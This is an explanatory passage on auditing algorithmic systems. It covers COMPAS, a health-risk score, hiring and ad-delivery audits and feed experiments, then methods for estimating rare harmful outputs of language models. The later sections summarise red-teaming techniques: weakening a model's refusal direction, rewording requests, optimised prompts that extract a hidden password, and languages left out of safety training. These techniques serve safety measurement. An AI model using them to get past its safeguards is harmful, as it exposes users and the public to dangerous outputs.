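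In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Through a public records request, it obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, fitted to 6,172 defendants assessed before trial, that predicted whether each had received a low score or a higher one. Its inputs were race, sex, age, previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, and 77% more likely to receive a higher score on the separate measure for violent crime.

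ProPublica also compared error rates, which required no surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

Race is not one of the 137 questions on the COMPAS form, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, so the dispute was about whether other answers served as proxies for it. The company equivant argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica had misspecified its regressions and wrongly concluded that there was racial bias. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the regression as a test of whether race was related to high scores after accounting for other factors, and maintained that those factors could not explain the racial gap.

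Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out part of the formula in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. The company's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three "subscales" calculated from groups of answers. The general score uses different subscales. Rudin and colleagues had all four inputs to the subscale on criminal involvement, eight of nine on violence, and three of five on noncompliance (such as breaking probation). They had none of the twelve inputs on work and education or the ten on substance abuse.

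Rudin and colleagues estimated the effect of age without needing the missing answers. According to the guide, only the two age terms can lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history, no risky answers and a first arrest at that age. Such a person's score depends only on age. The method assumes that the data include at least one such person at most ages, which they could check only for the subscales they had.

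These lowest scores fell along a curve as age increased, whereas the guide's formula, if it were exact, would give a straight line. The violence score fell by about 0.205 a year until age 22, then by 0.070 a year until 34, and more slowly after that. By this curve, an 18-year-old defendant scores 0.92 higher than a 24-year-old, a bigger difference than the 0.74 between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old.

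ProPublica's regression could not capture this, because it used only three age bands and put everyone under 25 in the same one. Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. If the youngest people in a band get the highest scores and more of them are black, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Including race barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. The researchers concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS probably depends only weakly on race, if at all, and that ProPublica's contrary claim relied on a faulty assumption about age.

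However, the small difference in accuracy makes the dependence on race look like almost nothing. Adding race reduced the error of all eight models in the comparison by about 2 to 3%. In the linear model of the general score, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562. About half of the defendants were black. If race is coded only as black or other, this improvement implies a gap of at least 0.22 points between the two groups, with known criminal history held equal. On the age curve for the general score, 0.22 points is equivalent to being four years younger, for a defendant under 33. One could fairly call this dependence weak.

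Because some inputs are missing, any remaining gap could have several explanations. The formula might give a lot of weight to answers about work and education, which Rudin and colleagues expected to be correlated with race. The county might have recorded criminal histories differently from how the researchers reconstructed them, or miscalculated some scores. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses can be verified only by the designers. They also point out that an accurate surrogate that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race. By the same reasoning, COMPAS could depend on race even if an accurate surrogate ignores it.

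*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers a reply that Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza wrote for Northpointe. Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's formula an informal description for practitioners that left out "appropriate variable transformations". Their statement is consistent with a curved effect of age but does not quite confirm one. They also objected that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none.

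The company also disclosed that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the relationship between the general score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, an improvement that the most flexible statistical models had not produced.

The partial reconstruction turned up some suspicious scores. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery and battery of police officers, had the lowest possible violence score. Missing answers might have raised a score, so they can explain one that looks too high, but not one that looks too low if, as the guide indicates, only age can reduce a score. Rudin and colleagues suspected that someone had entered data wrongly or left it out, but they could not confirm this without the formula and the original forms.

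Even knowing the exact formula would not settle whether COMPAS is used fairly. The commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* observes that the scores inform decisions that people make, and that no equation describes those decisions.

### How close agreement can hide a serious fault

R² and similar measures average errors over all inputs, so a large error that affects few people barely changes them. Suppose the lender's model deducts 20 points from self-employed women over 60, who make up 1% of applicants. The regulator's surrogate lacks this deduction but otherwise matches the model exactly. The average squared disagreement is 1% of 20², or 4. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15, their variance is 225, and R² is 1 − 4/225, or 0.982. That is higher than the average R² of the surrogates in the stroke study. Yet the deduction would make the lender refuse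 every woman in this group who would otherwise have cleared the cut-off by less than 20 points.

Simple surrogates are especially likely to miss such a deduction. A short linear model with one term each for age, sex and self-employment cannot represent a deduction that applies only when all three coincide. The fitting procedure is also unlikely to add a term for that combination, because doing so would barely improve average agreement. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a surrogate for the whole range of inputs can smooth away regions where the original behaves differently, and recommends reporting where the surrogate is unreliable.

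A regulator can do this by measuring agreement separately for each group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) did so for several surrogates and found that agreement within a subgroup could differ from the average by up to 13.5%. The group with the lowest agreement was not always the minority, so a regulator who checked only the smallest groups could miss it.

An auditor who can send queries can also look for rare faults directly. In one of the stroke models, Liu and Yang reversed the effect of being unconscious. This affected only 1% of patients, but it changed their log-odds by an average of 3.85, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in all three runs. It could invent patients, so it could test as many unconscious ones as it needed, even though they were rare in the trial.

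This is harder when a fault depends on a combination of answers, because there are usually too many combinations to check them all. Liu and Yang planted subgroups that were defined by two or three conditions and contained between 6% and 13% of patients, so their study did not test combinations as rare as the one in the lender's model.

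## Auditing systems in use from records and field experiments

A regulator can use queries and surrogates to learn what a model would do with a given input, and can also look at what a system has already done to people. If the lender keeps a record of each application, the decision and what happened afterwards, the regulator can use those records to judge the whole process, including the fraud filter and the loan officers who overrule the score. ProPublica audited COMPAS this way when it joined old scores to later criminal records and compared error rates.

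Records often leave the cause of a gap between groups unclear. Men and women who apply for loans, for example, also differ in income, age and much else. To isolate one cause, an auditor can run a field experiment, changing one detail, such as the name on an application, and observing how the live system responds.

### A health score and the patients it ranked

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

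The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, the researchers had the score, the data that went into it, and the diagnoses, laboratory results and costs that followed. They also knew what the maker had trained the algorithm to predict. They had no contact with the maker until they had finished the analysis.

They began by comparing patients with the same score. If the score measured medical need equally well for Black and White patients, those with the same score would be about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

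The researchers then simulated what would happen without this disparity. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% measures the size of the disparity, and a better algorithm would not necessarily reach it, because the swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, which no model knows in advance. Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up, compared with 14.1% when they trained one to predict costs.

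The disparity arose because the maker had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the health system spends an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and distrust of doctors. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

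The gap in illness, the gap in spending and the 46.5% all came from the records. An outsider with the same records but no knowledge of the objective could have noticed that the scores matched costs better than illness, and guessed why. But the outsider could not have ruled out other explanations, such as that insurance claims might have omitted more of Black patients' diagnoses and so given the algorithm worse information about them. Knowing the objective let the researchers identify the cause and suggest a remedy. The maker repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers and the maker then tried replacing the objective with a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

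The hospital's records also covered the doctors' choices. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The doctors therefore corrected little of the disparity, if any.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Obermeyer and colleagues could measure every patient's health, whatever the patient's score. The lender's regulator cannot measure repayment for every applicant, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose 90% of approved applicants repay, among both men and women. The lender approves 68% of men, so the share of all male applicants who would repay is between 61%, if none of the refused men would, and 93%, if all of them would. For women, with 56% approved, the range is 50% to 94%. The regulator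 therefore cannot tell from the records whether male or female applicants are more likely to repay. The lender could narrow these ranges by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of them would not repay.

Missing records caused a similar problem in a hiring audit. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search a commercial platform, TalentClue, and draw up shortlists for employers. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the platform matches and ranks candidates. The audit used about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

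Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell found larger gaps after separating the jobs by type. For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76, below the four-fifths benchmark. There was no such gap for part-time jobs. Women were also at a disadvantage for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, but not for those paying less.

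The platform, the staff or differences between the candidates could all have contributed to these gaps, but the records could not show which did. They lacked the search terms staff used, the candidates the platform left out of the results, the reasons staff rejected candidates, and the candidates' qualifications and experience. Even the nearly equal hiring figures are uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions.

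The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the hiring process had excluded them or someone had removed them from the data set.

### Matched profiles

Economists developed matched-profile audits to study human employers. These audits use applications that are identical except for one characteristic. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

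Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to call a candidate about a real job advertisement. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. (Two of the nine results lose their significance after a correction for testing many models.)

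The average gap understates how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers for the two candidates in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the White name and others the Black name, but they still matter to a candidate who lost an interview because of a name. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model might also treat two White names differently.

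Gao and colleagues tested models with one fixed instruction, but a company that sells hiring software may add its own instructions, filters and rankings. An auditor would have to submit the matched résumés to the finished product to learn how it treats them. Testing a finished product with matched pairs would still miss the lender's 12-point gap in approvals, because matching removes the income difference that causes it.

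### The same advertisement, run twice

An auditor can also vary a setting of the system itself. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to show housing advertisements to a mix of people closer to the mix in the audience that the advertiser had selected. It built a "Variance Reduction System" to do this. For race or gender, the settlement measures the mismatch as

variance = ½ × the sum, over every group, of |eligible share − delivered share|

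The eligible share is the group's share of all the advertisements that Meta recently showed to the selected audience. The delivered share is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. If men's eligible share is 50% but their delivered share is 40%, the variance is 10%. An outside reviewer paid by Meta checks compliance using summary figures that Meta supplies. The reviewer runs no test advertisements and can do little to verify those figures.

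Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system with an ordinary advertiser's access. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the system on, and once without the label. The six advertisements were for products such as hair care, golf and insurance. None was for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing advertisements. Using North Carolina voter records, the researchers built audiences with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. They tested each advertisement on three audiences for race and three for gender, which gave 36 pairs of labelled and unlabelled runs. Each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20.

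In all 18 pairs used to test variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the labelled advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. Four of the six hair-care advertisement pairs became more equal only in the sense that both groups saw the labelled version less.

The official reviewer would not have found this, because it receives no information about costs. The settlement's measure also counts how many times Meta shows an advertisement, rather than how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

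Imana and colleagues did not have Meta's data on eligible shares, so their finding on variance relies on estimates from the average delivery of the labelled advertisements. Those advertisements will tend to be close to their own average, even if it differs from the eligible shares. The experiment therefore shows that the system pulled different advertisements towards a common mix of people, but not that this was the mix the settlement requires. The results on reach and cost do not depend on this estimate, but they could reflect differences in competition from other advertisers, because the two versions in each pair ran on separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other.

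### Test accounts

What people see on a social media platform depends on their own behaviour as well as on the algorithm. Auditors can control that behaviour by using automated accounts, often called "sock puppets". *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, notes that such audits can reveal an algorithm's baseline tendencies without interference from user activity.

In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks, with locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models classified the recommended videos from their transcripts. Of the 567 runs, 323 were usable. The others failed for reasons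 such as lost internet connections and TikTok's bot detection, or had no suitable run to compare with.

The Republican accounts received about 12% more content that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences in popularity, measured by likes, views, comments, shares and follower numbers, could not explain the skew. TikTok might also use a measure of engagement that outsiders can't see, but they calculated that the two parties' videos would have to differ on that measure 98 times as much as they did on likes to explain the skew.

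Only 23% of the unique videos recommended had English transcripts, although the researchers found no significant partisan difference between these and a large sample of the rest. A larger limitation is that the accounts watched whatever came next, while real people skip videos, search and follow others. The study measures what TikTok recommends to a very passive viewer, and it cannot show whether the videos change anyone's mind.

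### Volunteers assigned to different feeds

An auditor needs real users to measure effects on people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in 2023 without the cooperation of X, formerly Twitter. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. The final sample was 4,965 people.

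About 1,200 of them had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who did not to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On a combined index of political attitudes, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These estimates are imprecise; the 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point difference, for instance, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The switch had no significant effect on which party people supported.

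Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people follow accounts while using the algorithm and keep seeing those accounts' posts after they leave it. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The same mechanism might also explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with Meta's cooperation, found no political effect from switching the algorithm off.

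The measured effect comes partly from the algorithm and partly from users' choices about which accounts to follow. An auditor should include both to learn what the algorithm does to people in practice, but should compare the feeds directly to learn how it ranks posts. Gauthier and colleagues also made this direct comparison, using a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each volunteer's two feeds. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithm's feed, and the share of posts from news organisations was 15.5 points lower.

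The comparison between switching on and switching off is less reliable than either result alone, because the researchers assigned feeds at random during the experiment but participants had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, for example. Adjusting for such differences did not change the pattern, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways. For most participants, the researchers also had to rely on self-reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

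Other researchers rearrange feeds with browser extensions, which lets them test rankings that the platform does not offer. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 X users saw, for ten days, more or fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Seeing more of these posts immediately increased sadness and anger, but an auditor would still have to find out how often X's own ranking promotes them.

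These experiments also cover only people willing to install the software and keep it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed its extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

### Changing systems and late evidence

A system can change while an auditor is studying it. In Barcelona, the gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the shortlisting rate for both groups roughly halved, from about 18% to 9%. That drop alone would have halved the gap, to about 3.3 points, so something else must have reduced it further. Galdón-Clavell could not determine from the records whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs had changed. A single average for the five years would not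 accurately describe the system in either 2017 or 2022.

If X altered its algorithm halfway through the experiment, random assignment would keep the comparison between the two groups fair, but the results would describe a mixture of two algorithms. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have done this without their knowledge. Their results appeared in 2026, more than two years after the experiment, and X may have changed its algorithm many times since. A platform can also cut a study short without changing its recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue their study of TikTok until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but stricter bot detection stopped them in November 2024.

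Another disadvantage of records is that auditors can find a harm only after it has happened. In October 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of patient records from 2013 to 2015, and health systems were still using the algorithm. An experiment with invented applicants can find a fault sooner, and without refusing a real person a loan or a job. Neither approach works well for severe but very rare harms. If an algorithm's mistakes killed one patient in a million, the records of 50,000 patients would probably include none of these deaths.

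## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

An auditor who finds no deaths among 50,000 patients can still put an upper limit on the rate at which an algorithm's mistakes kill patients. If a system fails at rate ε and the cases are independent, the probability of no failures in m cases is (1 − ε)^m. This probability is 5% when ε is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, a test would show no failures less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/m. For 50,000 patients, that limit is 60 deaths per million, which is 60 times the true rate if the mistakes kill one patient in a million.

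By the same reasoning, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to see at least one failure with probability 1 − η. For a failure rate ε of 1 in 100,000 and η = 5%, this is about 300,000 tests. Measuring the rate takes far more tests than seeing one failure. An estimate from m tests typically has a relative error of about 1/√(mε), so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100/ε tests. For a failure that happens once in a billion runs, this is about 100 billion runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

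Such low rates matter when a system is heavily used. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). A failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

The lender's model always gives the same application the same score, so its failures are rare only if the applications that cause them are rare. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can also fail in a small fraction of its answers to a single request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when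 it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the tester deliberately chooses cases that are likely to fail, and then gives each failure less weight to make up for this. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use, and q(x) is its probability in the test, then after k tests

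estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum, over the k tests, of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not.

Suppose one of the lender's applicants in 10,000 has a foreign pension, and the model wrongly refuses 20% of these people but makes no other mistakes. The true failure rate is 2 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests would have a 98% chance of showing no failures. The regulator instead gives half of the 1,000 test applicants a foreign pension. Such people are now 5,000 times as common as in real life, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 100 of the 500 fail. Their weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 2 in 100,000.

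Suppose the model also refuses everyone who has changed their surname twice, and that these people make up another one in 10,000 applicants. The true rate is then 12 in 100,000. The regulator's other 500 test applicants will include none of these people 95% of the time, and the estimate will still be about 2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. In most of the remaining cases they will include one, whose weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about 202 in 100,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions is correct, but a regulator who runs the test once will probably get a figure that is much too low. Nothing in the results would look wrong, because all 100 observed failures would have the same weight.

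### Searching for failures or extrapolating from internal values

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early comparison, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling against methods that work without observing a failure. They used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran billions of inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be much use.

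Both importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that pushed the model towards the target token. One changed the frequency of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that mattered.

The better of the two extrapolation methods recorded the model's final activations, split each recording into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns n recordings into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 recordings would give about 4.3 billion. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

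Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation. The bell curve method did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. However, Wu and Hilton describe a case where searching for failures would not work. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2^256 possible outputs. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but we can estimate that output's probability as about 1 in 2^256 by treating the outputs as random.

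Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring the methods, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their error measure was undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real auditor would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them, while the better extrapolation method tended to overestimate.

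Parulekar and Liu proposed an alternative based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into several more common steps. If one input in ten reaches a certain danger score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on, six steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. A tester can measure each step with a modest sample. Their version uses artificial activations drawn from a fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on the fit. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it had the lowest error on two of the three models and nearly tied for lowest on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor of a system that could kill people might reasonably prefer the older method for that tendency.

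### Using an unsafe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They found a direction in each model's activations that was associated with refusing requests, and partly removed it to make the model less safe. They then brought this version closer to the original by blending the two and letting the original finish each answer. They sampled answers from the adjusted version, had another language model judge which were harmful, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original was to give it relative to the adjusted version.

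They compared the results with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. An answer that rare has a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 ordinary samples.

The comparison covers only moderately rare failures. By the 3/m rule, 10,000 samples without a failure show only that the probability of failure is below 3 in 10,000, so they cannot confirm the estimate of 5 in a trillion that Angell and colleagues report for one request to Phi-4. The method also requires the model's weights, so an auditor with black-box access can't use it. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into its estimates.

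Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate another way, such as whether a given token appears anywhere in a short text. Their method retrains a copy of the model to make the event more common, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million weights, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. That figure includes the retraining.

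The method's advantage was much smaller for events that could happen in more varied ways. For events in which three given tokens all appeared, in any order, it was at most 11 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. For the most common of these events, which occurred in 0.66% of texts, ordinary sampling was almost 150 times as efficient as the method.

Yang and colleagues also explain why a bad estimate can pass a common check. Testers often look at whether the observed failures have similar weights, because a few very large weights make an estimate unreliable. But if the altered model rarely fails in some way that the original does, the sample will miss those failures and their large weights. The regulator would miss the applicants with two surname changes in the same way.

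A tester can avoid altering the model by using a form of splitting. Liu and colleagues pause a model at intervals while it writes many answers to the same request. They group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure, then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many. Copies split the original answer's weight equally, so ten copies of an answer with a weight of 0.01 each get a weight of 0.001. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, although a poor grouping saves little effort. The grouping can use the model's activations, which again requires white-box access.

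Any of these searches can fail to find an example. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a random walk through possible answers. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Successful searches can also be risky. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test, so they study forecasts based on near-failures.

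### Forecasting from near-failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "elicitation probability" of a query, the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. If a chatbot complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 times, the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. Two queries that the model refused in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, so these probabilities are informative even when the test produced no failures.

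Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect the points for the highest scores to lie close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

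Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts one query in 100 at an elicitation probability of 10^−12 or more, and one in 1,000 at 10^−9 or more. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 6.75 at 10,000 queries and 5.06 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about one success in 115,000 attempts.

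To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, although a chatbot could reveal the same information in many other words.

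The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

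In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They did not test forecasts for millions or billions of queries, because checking them would have cost too much.

The overall risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce it. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

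Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a simpler way to predict the risk from unseen queries. If F is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. They had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, used a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries as the test set, and accurately predicted the worst case among the rest.

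This was an easy test, however. With 25 versions of each request and a random split, almost every request had versions in both sets, so the new queries were mostly new wordings of requests already tested. Wording does matter, since rewording one request raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. But the experiment does not show how well the method would predict answers to questions on a new subject. The formula also can't predict an elicitation probability higher than the highest among the test queries. For any τ above that maximum, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero.

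### When the worst failures have a separate cause

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the line fitted to the highest test scores continues to hold beyond them. Random sampling can satisfy the first assumption, but the second can still fail badly.

In the earlier example, the regulator uses a test of 1,000 queries to forecast that the worst of 100,000 will succeed once in 115,000 attempts. Suppose that one query in 20,000 is in a language that the developer left out of the safety training, and that the model always complies with these queries. The test has a 95% chance of containing none of them, but the 100,000 real queries will contain about five, so the worst elicitation probability will be 1. Examining the fitted line more closely would not reveal the problem, because a test without these queries would produce the same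 1,000 scores if the model refused them.

Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by giving a language model a secret password and instructing it never to reveal it. They then tried to extract the password with moderately difficult prompts and a few much stronger ones, which an algorithm had optimised against the model. The stronger prompts made up 0.32% of the total. If prompts are drawn independently, a test of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none of the stronger ones, while a deployment with 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecast from the test was usually too low, as they intended.

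The same thing can happen with prompts that nobody designed to break the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum used real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts. The errors may have a separate cause, or the scores may follow a curve that bends upwards instead of a straight line.

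These results do not contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who had one model write all the requests for a given substance from similar instructions. Requests written that way are probably more alike than real users' requests, and so less likely to include a rare kind that behaves differently.

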